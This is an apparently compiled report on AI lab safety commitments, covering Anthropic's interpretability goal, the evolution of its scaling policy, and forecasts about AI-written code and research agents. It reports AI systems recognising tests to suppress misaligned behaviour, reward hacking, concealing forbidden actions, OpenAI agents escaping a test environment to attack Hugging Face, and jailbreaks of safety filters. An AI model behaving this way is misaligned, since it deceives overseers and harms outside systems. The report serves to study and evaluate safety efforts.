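The plan works only if AI becomes good at alignment research before it becomes dangerous in other ways, which may be its greatest weakness. Brockman told Stratechery that when people wait for AI to take over a job, "it takes a little bit longer than you expect". He was talking about programming and security, but a delay would matter more in alignment. The plan's automated alignment researcher did not yet exist in September 2026. By then, OpenAI had already rated GPT-6 Astra a critical cybersecurity risk, and a group of its agents had escaped a test environment and attacked another company, Hugging Face, as Kahn reported.

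## Anthropic's 2027 goal for interpretability

Anthropic has set a 2027 goal for interpretability, which is research that explains a model's behaviour from its internal workings. In April 2025, Amodei wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that the company aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by that year. This is a narrower safety problem than the one OpenAI gave its Superalignment team.

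Training adjusts billions of numbers in a language model until it performs well, and people can't tell from those numbers why the model chose one word over another. Amodei argued that this makes deception especially hard to rule out, because a deceptive model might behave well whenever people test it. He compared relying on its behaviour to asking someone whether they are a terrorist. He wanted something closer to a medical scan, which would look inside the model and find tendencies to lie or seek power, as well as vulnerabilities to jailbreaks.

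### A target for 2027 and a forecast for the 2030s

Amodei also wrote in the essay that he would "bet strongly" that, on its current trajectory, interpretability would become a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035. The 2027 date was a target, and his forecast for a full "MRI for AI" was three to eight years later. The two statements are compatible because a full diagnosis is harder than detecting most problems. But quoting only the 2027 date makes him sound more confident than he was.

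He based his optimism on recent results. A year earlier, he wrote, nobody could identify millions of concepts inside a model or trace its reasoning, and now Anthropic could do both. The company had also run an exercise in which one team gave a model a flaw, such as a tendency to exploit loopholes, and other teams tried to identify it. Several succeeded, some with help from interpretability tools.

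Amodei seems to have chosen 2027 because he thought the tools would be needed by then. He believed that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, and he considered it basically unacceptable for people to know nothing about how such systems work. He cited the possibility that this AI might arrive before interpretability was ready as a reason to restrict chip exports to China. He thought the restrictions could give democracies a lead of one or two years, and that they could use part of it to get interpretability ready.

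### What the goal would require

Researchers first need to find the concepts that a model represents. Some of its neurons, the small units that make up the network, respond to one recognisable thing, but most neurons in language models seemed to respond to a mix of unrelated things. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that the model stores more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept across many neurons. To separate the concepts, researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to express the model's activity as a combination of a few "features" from a very long list. Many features match an idea that people can name, such as music that expresses discontent.

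Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model. Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts, in which case the company had found about 3% at most.

Researchers also need to know how concepts combine into an answer. Amodei called these combinations circuits and expected a model to contain millions of them. Anthropic had traced only a small number, by hand.

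The hardest requirement is to show that the search missed nothing important. Suppose a fraction p of models have a dangerous hidden goal, and a scan detects such goals with probability d and never raises a false alarm. If the scan finds nothing, the probability that the model is dangerous is

p(1 − d) ÷ [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)].

If one model in ten is dangerous and the scan catches 90% of hidden goals, a clean result cuts the risk from 10% to about 1%. If the scan catches only 25%, a clean result cuts the risk only to about 8%.

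The scan also has to stay independent of training. Amodei compared it to a test set, the data that researchers hold back to check a model after training. If developers reward a model for doing well on the scan, the model may learn to pass without becoming safer.

### How attribution graphs work

Anthropic's main method in 2025 was the attribution graph, a partial map of the steps between one prompt and one answer. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied this four-step method to the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku.

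1. Train a replacement model that imitates the original but uses features, 30 million in this case, instead of neurons.
2. Run it on a single prompt and record every gap between its activity and the original's as an "error node". Nobody can interpret these nodes, but they show how much of the explanation is missing.
3. Draw a graph of the active features and how strongly each one affects the others and the answer. Then remove the parts that matter little and group similar features by hand.
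4. Test the graph on the original model, by suppressing a group of features and checking whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

One prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph had a path from "Dallas" to "Texas", another from "Texas" and "capital" to "Austin", and a shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model used the state as an intermediate step.

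The method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts that Lindsey and colleagues tried. The published examples came from that quarter, and even in those the graphs captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. The method also did not explain how the model forms its attention patterns, which control how information moves between words.

The one-quarter figure doesn't measure how often the method would detect a problem, because a tool could flag a problem without explaining the whole answer, or explain most of an answer and overlook the dangerous part. But Lindsey and colleagues also saw a "very significant likelihood" that their method would miss the computation that mattered, and wrote that finding no problems would be only modest evidence that a model was safe. They published this in March 2025, the month before Amodei's essay. They were more cautious about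 their method than a reader of the 2027 goal might assume.

### Google DeepMind's pragmatic turn

Google DeepMind's interpretability team stopped treating complete explanation as its main aim in 2025. In an interview with Wiblin that July, the team's leader, Neel Nanda, supported the more modest standard of detecting 90% of the concepts a model is using 90% of the time, with other safety methods filling the gaps.

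Nanda, Engels and colleagues explained the change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (1 December 2025). They were disappointed with the progress of ambitious interpretability work, including their own. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and measured success by how closely the features reproduced a model's activity. These scores improved, but nobody knew how good a score had to be for the tool to be useful. When the team tried practical tasks, the results were often poor. For example, they had predicted that detectors built from features would work better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false.

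They also listed obstacles that more effort might not remove. The gap between the features and the network's real activity showed no sign of closing. Networks often compensate when researchers disable a part, which makes experiments harder to interpret. Models had also begun to work through long chains of reasoning and use outside tools, so there was far more to explain than a single answer.

Their alternative was to pick a concrete safety problem, try the simplest method first and measure whether it worked. Their leading example came from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0%, but this was because the model had become much better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers identified a pattern of activity associated with being tested and subtracted it while the model ran, the rate rose to about 8%. They had found the pattern by comparing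 just one pair of prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better.

Nanda and colleagues did not rule out that full explanation could succeed with more time, and they did not call for others to stop trying. Still, some readers of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, thought the team was giving up too much. One argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would be useful, so demanding a practical payoff steers people away from major discoveries. A long-standing critic of the field complained instead that the disappointing results had been foreseeable for years.

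### Translating internal activity into text

Anthropic has since found a more direct way to read a model's internal activity. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model they want to study. One copy learns to turn a list of numbers from inside the model into a written description. The other sees only the description and tries to reconstruct the numbers:

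activity → description → reconstructed activity.

Training rewards the pair when the reconstruction is close to the original, so a description helps only if it contains information about the activity. In the researchers' tests, the descriptions became more informative as training went on.

The company used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which the model represented that it was being tested but didn't mention this in its output. The researchers supported these findings with other methods. In a separate benchmark, AI agents investigated a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned. Agents with access to the descriptions did better than those using the comparison methods.

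The weakness is that the training only requires a description to help the second copy rebuild the numbers, not to be true or even readable. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that the translator can describe thoughts the model never had, and that nobody can trace which part of the activity produced a given statement. This is a serious problem for a safety tool, though less so if auditors treat the text as a lead to investigate rather than as proof.

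Simpler tools can catch some specific problems. A probe is a small classifier that checks a model's internal activity for one kind of problem. Running it adds almost no computation, because the model has already done most of the calculation. In January 2026, Anthropic and Google DeepMind independently published designs for probes that could catch misuse in real products, according to *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026). Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes for reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by cheating at its task. But a probe usually needs labelled examples of a problem, so it is poorly suited to finding problems nobody has thought of.

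### Anthropic's change of priorities

In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced on 3 December that Anthropic's team had made a similar change. The team had mainly aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into components and describing how these interact. Over the previous year, it had moved towards work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

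This was partly because a complete account had proved difficult, while translation into text was working better. The need had also become more urgent. Developers rely heavily on chain-of-thought monitoring, but Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. AI systems had also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators wanted to know why.

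Anthropic now runs monitors based on such tools in production, but Lindsey wrote that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The day before, the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) had similarly cautioned that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits are poorly understood.

Some researchers think the field is turning away from full explanation too early. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that researchers had misread the classic evidence for superposition. Almost no neurons in the last layer of an early image model had seemed interpretable. Cammarata found that 99–100% were interpretable in a network of the same size, trained on the same data, with ordinary design improvements. If language models are as interpretable, researchers could study their neurons directly instead of using the imperfect replacement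 models.

Sceptics replied quickly. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of press coverage, Chris Potts of Stanford University called the argument little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. Practical results so far are mixed. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that single neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than trained classifiers. They did this work as part of an Anthropic fellowship, so the company has not abandoned research on model components.

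### What would count as meeting the goal

"By 2027" could mean by the start of that year or by its end. Anthropic had four weeks left before the start of 2027 when Lindsey's announcement appeared, and it will almost certainly miss that date. Some of the work in the new plan could produce results by the end of 2027, but the 18-month horizon runs to June 2028.

Anthropic can change its plan without dropping the goal, because Amodei promised detection, and a tool can detect a problem without explaining everything else in the model. Moving effort from full explanation to monitoring may even improve the company's chances. Changing a plan publicly, with reasons, also seems better than following a failing method until the deadline. The risk is that the goal gets easier as the methods change. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), all of the company's recent system cards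 (the safety reports it publishes with new models) now include interpretability evidence. That shows the tools are in use, but not what share of problems they find.

Amodei did not define "reliably", "most" or "problems", so a fair test would need definitions of all three. The exercise he described in 2025 is a good starting point. Outside researchers could plant many different flaws in models as capable as Anthropic's best, mix in some models without planted flaws, and ask auditors to identify which models have them. One group of auditors would have interpretability tools and another would see only the models' behaviour and written reasoning. Comparing the two groups' results would show how much the tools add.

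"Most" means more than half, but "reliably" suggests a higher detection rate, perhaps 80% or 90%, with few false alarms and similar results for each serious type of flaw. A small number of trials would leave that rate uncertain. If auditors found 18 of 20 planted flaws, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 68% to 99%.

Planted flaws may be easier to find than ones that arise naturally in training, so a second test would count how many of the problems that emerge after a model's release the scan had already flagged. Anthropic could pass both tests with probes and text translations alone, without explaining most of what happens inside its models. That would meet the 2027 goal as Amodei worded it, but not the team's older ambition of understanding models completely.

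## Anthropic's scaling policy and the expectations behind it

Anthropic's best-known safety commitment, its first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), took effect on 19 September 2023. Unlike the company's 2027 goal for interpretability, which has a date but no penalty for missing it, the policy set no dates. Anthropic (2023) promised to have certain safeguards ready before its models gained certain abilities, and to pause if they weren't ready. The policy was voluntary and contained few explicit forecasts, but it could only work if Anthropic was right about how testing, engineering and politics would develop.

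### How the 2023 policy worked

Anthropic wanted to prevent catastrophes, which it defined as large-scale devastation that a model directly causes, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), based on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Each level matched a degree of danger with a set of safeguards.

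Anthropic classified Claude 2, its model at the time, as ASL-2. Models at this level showed early signs of dangerous abilities but were too unreliable to help an attacker much. A model reached ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, for example with biological weapons, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help.

Before training an ASL-3 model, Anthropic had to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The protection had to make theft by criminals and terrorists unlikely, and theft even by a state expensive. Anthropic could release the model only if leading experts had tried and failed to get it to help cause a catastrophe. Anthropic left ASL-4 undefined but promised to define it before training an ASL-3 model.

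Anthropic promised to pause training or delay releases if its models improved faster than its safeguards, and to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

### One threshold worked through

For its autonomy test, for example, Anthropic listed five sample tasks, each of which would take a human expert about two to eight hours. In one, the model had to build a fake copy of Anthropic's service that stole customers' access keys. In another, it had to write a program that spread by itself to poorly protected computers. The model got ten tries at each task, with a budget of about $1,000 per try, and a single success counted as a pass. It reached the threshold if it passed at least half the tasks.

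The alarm was deliberately sensitive. If a model succeeded in 10% of its tries at every task, and the tries were independent, its chance of passing any one task would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Its chance of passing at least three of the five, and so triggering the alarm, would be about 77%.

Anthropic also had to test often enough, so it planned to test every three months and whenever a model's "effective compute" had grown fourfold. Effective compute counts better training methods as extra computing power. The company aimed to set the alarm threshold so that a model would need six times more effective compute to become dangerous. Even if a model crossed the threshold just after one test, the next would come before its effective compute had grown more than fourfold from that level.

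If a test raised the alarm and ASL-3 security was ready, training could continue. If the security wasn't ready, Anthropic had to pause and investigate. If it found a false alarm, it had to write better tests and update the policy, with its board's approval, before continuing. If the danger was real, training had to wait for the safeguards. If the model had already passed the danger threshold, the company would lock down the weights and consider deleting them.

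Anthropic withdrew this threshold after 13 months. Reaching it would now prompt only more testing and faster preparation. The company said it had wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats, and that it no longer thought such abilities required ASL-3 safeguards. It also dropped the sixfold margin because the science of testing was too immature to show how large the margin should be.

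### Tests that gave no clear answer

In 2023 Anthropic wrote that nobody could put a true upper limit on what a model can do, and that experts disagreed about which abilities mattered and how to measure them. But its response plan relied on test results to determine whether a model was close to the next level.

Anthropic (2026) explained version 3.0 of the policy on 24 February 2026, writing that the thresholds had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

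The company could still protect its own models when in doubt, as it did when it activated ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. But the thresholds were also meant to persuade governments and competitors to act, and the uncertainty did more damage to that purpose, because being unable to rule out a risk is a weak argument for asking a whole industry to slow down.

### Safeguards that were possible, and ones that weren't

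Anthropic expected the ASL-3 requirements to become "difficult, binding constraints" within a year or two, and it activated them after 20 months. That was a reasonably good forecast. In 2026 it reported that the safeguards, which included classifiers that block help with chemical and biological weapons, had been feasible at a reasonable cost.

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky (2026) gives the policy much of the credit for these classifiers. He helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and later led the work on version 3.0 at Anthropic. He writes that blocking jailbreaks required many departments to cooperate, and that they did so because the goal had been publicly declared.

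The success has limits. In the month it activated ASL-3, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the list of thieves its security had to stop. It argued that for biological and chemical weapons, jailbreaks were a more likely danger than theft. In the comments on Karnofsky's post, Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, estimated that about ten hours of work could jailbreak any model. Researchers who had broken Anthropic's filters corrected him, explaining that the well-known example involved a chemical weapon, which the filters did not yet cover, and that a later method that worked for biology took about 40 hours. They reported that method, and Anthropic fixed the flaw.

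Anthropic's early sketch of ASL-4, one of the higher levels, in 2023 called for security that would make theft prohibitively costly for states, even with help from many employees and from the model itself. The company expected this to require new research and several years of planning. By 2026 it thought that such safeguards might be impossible without collective action, citing a finding by the research organisation RAND that the strictest security standard was "currently not possible". According to Karnofsky, Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that models would reach the relevant thresholds within two years. He saw no way to be ready by then without pausing, potentially for years.

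### Companies copied the policy, but governments did not enforce a pause

Anthropic also hoped to start a "race to the top" in which competitors adopted similar policies and governments turned them into law. This partly happened. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, counts 11 other companies that have done so. California, New York and the European Union now require leading developers to publish such frameworks.

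But these laws mainly require companies to publish their plans. Karnofsky does not think any government has come close to requiring ambitious safeguards or a pause under set conditions. Anthropic had hoped that the world would clearly see the dangers by the time models reached the higher thresholds. In February 2026, however, it wrote that government action had been slow and that policy had shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei later compared politicians to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello.

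This hope was more reasonable in 2023 than it looks now. Leading scientists had just begun to warn publicly of catastrophe, Britain was about to host an international summit on AI safety, and the United States was preparing an executive order on AI.

### What version 3.0 changed

The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) shows how the commitments developed.

| Version | Date | Main changes |
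|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | Safety levels, test thresholds and the commitment to pause |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Autonomy threshold becomes a checkpoint, with a new threshold for AI that speeds up AI research |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | More thresholds, but no promise to define tests for each level by the time models reach the one below |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders |
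| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Complete rewrite without a general commitment to pause alone |

Anthropic followed this with version 3.1 on 2 April 2026.

Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The ASL-3 safeguards are in the first group. Protection against theft by states is now in the second, and Anthropic wrote that it could not commit to following those recommendations on its own. Its main reason was that if a careful company paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It acknowledged that this had not yet happened.

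Anthropic has kept part of its old commitment. If it has an extremely capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it has a significant lead. Williams and Freund point out that the old policy began with strict safeguards that Anthropic could relax if competitors were careless, while the new one begins with weaker safeguards that it will strengthen if competitors strengthen theirs or fall far behind.

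In exchange, Anthropic promised to report on the risks of its models every three to six months and to publish a list of safety goals, the Frontier Safety Roadmap.

### Karnofsky's account of the mistakes

Karnofsky had pushed for the change since February 2025. He attributes it to flaws in the policy's design rather than to a sudden rise in risk or a recent political disappointment. He had imagined a single line that models would cross early enough to prevent serious harm but late enough for the evidence to persuade governments. In practice, there was a wide "grey zone" in which nobody could show either that a model was safe or that it was dangerous.

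He also thinks the policy's goals were badly chosen. They were based on what would make the risk low, regardless of whether a company could achieve it. The jailbreak goal was ambitious but achievable, so people worked hard on it. The goals for ASL-4 were so distant that teams could choose only between long shots and ordinary improvements, and the urgency disappeared.

His most troubling claim is that the thresholds gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed one. Under the old policy, such an admission could have forced the company to stop alone. That would have hurt the company badly and, in his view, done the public little good. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities or that safeguards were on track. He doesn't believe Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions as a result.

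Karnofsky's account is credible partly because it embarrasses his employer, though it also supports the rewrite he led. The pressure arose because Anthropic judged its own models, so instead of removing the pause, the company could have given that decision to outsiders. Karnofsky replies that outside review is still experimental and that truly independent reviewers are hard to find. Version 3.0 requires outside review only when a report covers an extremely capable model and leaves out important information.

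### The case that Anthropic broke a promise

Critics can point to the company's own words. In Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a response to the British government, the company wrote that it was adopting the policy "unilaterally" and called the pause perhaps the policy's most notable feature. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment" not to train or release dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

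Habryka wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the Responsible Scaling Policy bound the company so that it could not give in to later temptation. He believes this misled people about strategy. When he argued that China would steal the weights of any powerful American model, some people answered that Anthropic had committed to preventing that. He had long said that such security was unachievable, and he calls the episode "a pretty major strike" against the company's calibration. He also thinks the AI safety field spent years on tests and conditional promises when it should have campaigned for direct limits on AI development.

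The evidence that people relied on the promise is mostly his own recollection. Another commenter had often discussed security against state attackers with funders and policy specialists and had never heard anyone mention the RSP. But anyone who did rely on the promise had good reason to, given how Anthropic described it.

Competition was also foreseeable. In its 2023 introduction to scaling policies, METR considered what would happen if careful companies slowed down while others rushed ahead, and suggested an escape clause that would let a company continue if it openly admitted that its work was no longer safe. The first version of Anthropic's policy had a much narrower exception for extreme emergencies, such as a reckless rogue state. In a footnote, Anthropic rejected the argument it would later use, writing that the danger of other companies' models did not make it acceptable for its own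 to be dangerous. Williams and Freund record that version 2.0 widened the exception to cover any developer about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards.

Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher whose earlier comments Habryka quoted, replied that he had only been explaining what the policy said at the time and had always described regulation as essential to the plan. Habryka answered that a company has not committed to pausing if it can rewrite the commitment when the time comes. Karnofsky objected that Anthropic could not change the policy at will, because the rewrite took a year of hard work.

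Karnofsky opposed keeping the promise and relying on the escape clause if necessary. He expected that nobody would react if the company publicly used it, and that other companies would learn to drop their commitments as soon as they became inconvenient.

Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but came to support it on balance. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise that a company won't keep. They still worry that competitors will weaken their commitments without becoming more open. They also argue that if competition is the real problem, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation, and that it could have made unconditional promises that are easy to keep, such as a minimum number of safety staff.

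### Wrong predictions and changes of will

By February 2026, both the technical prediction that tests would give clear answers and the political prediction that governments would respond to the evidence had failed.

State-proof security is harder to classify. Karnofsky writes that in 2023 he already doubted anyone could achieve it if powerful AI arrived very soon. He supported the goal anyway because he assumed companies would object to anything impossible and people would eventually "figure something out".

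Neither kind of error forced Anthropic to drop its commitment to pause in February 2026. The company did not think its safeguards had fallen behind its models, and it had known about the problem of competition since 2023, so the decision was mainly a change in what it was willing to promise. Karnofsky never wanted careful companies to stop alone, but he did not join the staff until 2025. The public documents don't show whether Anthropic's leaders intended to stop in 2023 and later changed their minds, or had always doubted they would and let the wording suggest otherwise.

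### The six-week delay of November 2026

Karnofsky also predicted in February that no leading AI company would slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like the RSP. Companies soon began to slow down for other reasons. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) reports that after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its model training. Anthropic temporarily changed its pace around the start of September. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that this was a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than ad hoc decisions.

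Later that month Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies had to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. On 30 November he announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. StanislavKrym (2026) reproduces the passage in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Anthropic had decided that it needed better alignment and security for the next generation, and Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company would extend the delay if necessary. Anthropic's shares had begun trading less than two weeks before the announcement.

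This pause is close to what the 2023 policy would have required, since the company stopped a training run until its safeguards improved. But Amodei justified it by a higher standard Anthropic had recently set itself, rather than a threshold outsiders could check. One reader on LessWrong asked whether the delay was just a normal gap between training runs. Another thought an employee would expose a fake pause. Amodei still considers a general halt "infeasible and undesirable", though he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

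The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects the delay to have little effect on the pace of AI. In the group's model, described in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), dangerous capabilities arrive a median of two to three days later, about 5–7% of the six weeks, because other research continues. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. He expects a larger effect from another of Amodei's measures, an experimental 14-day wait before Anthropic uses each new frontier model to improve later ones. If Anthropic kept up this wait as AI took over more of its research, the wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four.

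Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He was considering how much the delay hurts Anthropic, whereas Lifland's estimate of two or three days is for the time it gains everyone else. Karnofsky judges safety measures by how much they reduce risk relative to the business pain they cause, and by that test a six-week delay that gains two or three days would do poorly. But Lifland's estimate leaves out Amodei's main reason for the delay, which is to make the model better aligned and harder to steal.

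## Dates for AI that writes code and does research

Leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI have also predicted when AI would take over parts of their employees' work. In March 2025 Amodei said AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, which proved too early. In October 2025 OpenAI's leaders set a date of September 2026 for an automated "research intern", and on 6 September 2026 the company announced that it had one.

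### Ninety percent of the code

Amodei made his prediction while answering a question about jobs at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. In the transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he described a world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code" and said, "I think we'll be there in three to six months". He added that AI "may" be writing essentially all of the code in twelve months. Programmers would still have to decide what an app should do, how it should fit with other code and whether its design was secure. He therefore expected them to become more productive at first, until AI could do those tasks too.

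The six months in Amodei's prediction ended in September 2025. Nobody had an exact figure for the whole industry, but the prediction was far too high. Claude, Anthropic's own chatbot, gave it an F when The Information asked. Citing industry surveys, Claude estimated that AI generated about 40% of all code but only 20–25% of the code that reached production. The estimate is rough, but the true share of production code would have to be about four times as high for Amodei to have been right.

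In October, Amodei defended the prediction, telling Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, that it was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and a number of companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether AI wrote 90% of all code at Anthropic, Amodei said it did on many teams, but not uniformly.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, examined the claim that month in Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* He estimated from public statements and conversations with Anthropic employees that AI wrote about 50% of the lines the company merged into its shared code. Only a minority of teams had reached 90%. He concluded that the prediction had failed even if it applied only to Anthropic, a reading he considered charitable. Amodei had been discussing employment in general, so his audience had good reason to think he meant the whole industry.

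### What the percentage measures

Part of the dispute is about which code to count. Greenblatt thought AI's share of the code at Anthropic might be close to 90% if the count included every useful script, even one run once and thrown away. He argued that most people mean code that others will keep using.

Anthropic gave a more careful figure in June 2026, when its *When AI builds itself* reported that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged as of May, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. According to a footnote, its leaders' public estimates of 90% or more also covered scripts and experimental code. The 80% may be too low, because Anthropic can't trace all of Claude's work and because other software, not people, produced some of the remaining lines. By this measure, the prediction was at least close to true at Anthropic eight months after the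 deadline.

The rest of the industry was further behind. JetBrains surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers for *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026). On average, they estimated that AI agents had written about 47% of their code in the previous month, and only about 22% put the figure above 80%. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) reports a higher share for Google, though that figure includes code that engineers had to approve.

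| Code counted | Date | Share written by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Production code across the industry, Claude's estimate | September 2025 | 20–25% |
| Merged code at Anthropic, Greenblatt's estimate | October 2025 | About 50% |
| New code at Google | Autumn 2025 | 50% |
| New code at Google | April 2026 | 75% |
| Merged code at Anthropic, company figure | May 2026 | Over 80% |
| All code at Anthropic, leaders' estimate | Mid-2026 | 90% or more |
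| Professional developers' own code, survey average | May–July 2026 | About 47% |

Greenblatt also estimated how much the miss should count against Amodei. "Three to six months" suggests a midpoint of four and a half, which he took to mean about a 65% chance of success by month six and a 35% chance of failure. Someone certain of failure would have given it only about three times as much probability as Amodei did, so one such miss is modest evidence of overconfidence. Greenblatt was more troubled that Amodei had called the prediction true without clearly correcting himself. He still wanted AI leaders to make more short-term predictions, with clearer criteria, and said he would go out of his way to praise them for it.

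### From more code to more research

Even an accurate figure for the share of code written by AI would not show how much faster people work. Greenblatt guessed that engineers who had AI write 90% of their code would become less than twice as productive, since AI makes it easy to produce code of little value. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but said this almost certainly overstated the real productivity gain.

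Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated what the eightfold increase means for research. Suppose coding used to take up a fraction β of a researcher's time, code output rises M-fold, and AI does nothing to speed up the rest of the job. A standard economic model then gives

increase in research output per person = M^β.

With M = 8 and β = ½, each researcher produces about 2.8 times as much. Kwa settled on roughly 2.5 because AI probably speeds up unimportant code more than important code. The estimate depends heavily on whether a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. In an older METR trial, developers wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI, and a correction of that size would lower the estimate to about two. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

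A company's overall progress speeds up less than its researchers do, because experiments also need compute. Using Greenblatt's proposed formula, Kwa calculated that a 2.8-fold gain per researcher would make research overall about 1.8 times faster. This is compatible with Anthropic's statement in April 2026 that AI had fallen well short of doubling the company's pace of progress.

People also have to check the extra code. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied 718 firms and found that AI agents increased coding productivity more than they increased the amount of finished software. Reviews took longer, and a larger share of changes needed revision. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) calculated that even Anthropic's non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their AI agents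 produce.

### OpenAI's research intern

Jungco (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, reports that Altman predicted in October 2025 that OpenAI would have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a more capable AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI calls both dates goals, so they were targets as well as forecasts.

In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI announced that it had built the intern, which it defined as a system that can carry out "well-defined research tasks ...", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition includes no minimum success rate. OpenAI wrote the definition, collected the data and graded the result, so the announcement is weaker evidence than an outside test with criteria fixed in advance.

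Its most quoted statistic is that, by mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Before June, total agent time had been lower than human working time. Jungco points out that the figure measures how long agents run, not how much they achieve. It means 24.8 hours of agent time for every eight hours of human work, and one person can easily run several agents at once. A slow agent that makes mistakes and starts again also adds to the total. Wilmers and colleagues found a higher ratio at Anthropic, with six hours of interactive agent use for every hour an employee worked. The two companies may count agent time differently.

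OpenAI also found that its researchers were each running more experiments than at any time since it began counting in January 2025. But the company had much more compute by then, so it is hard to tell how much of the increase came from agents. The evidence about technical help is more convincing. Staff reported that agents were very good at troubleshooting the company's research software, and fewer researchers were asking colleagues for technical help. Attendance fell at several teams' help sessions for experiments, and one team ended its sessions to work on other improvements.

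The data on completed tasks are more relevant to the definition. OpenAI sorted tasks by how long they would take a person and used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded. Success rates generally rose from January to July for both short and long tasks, but more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention. At an OpenAI event on 29 September, research lead Tejal Patwardhan said the company's models completed more than a third of day-long research tasks without human help, according to Constantin's *‘We now have an AI research intern’* (2026).

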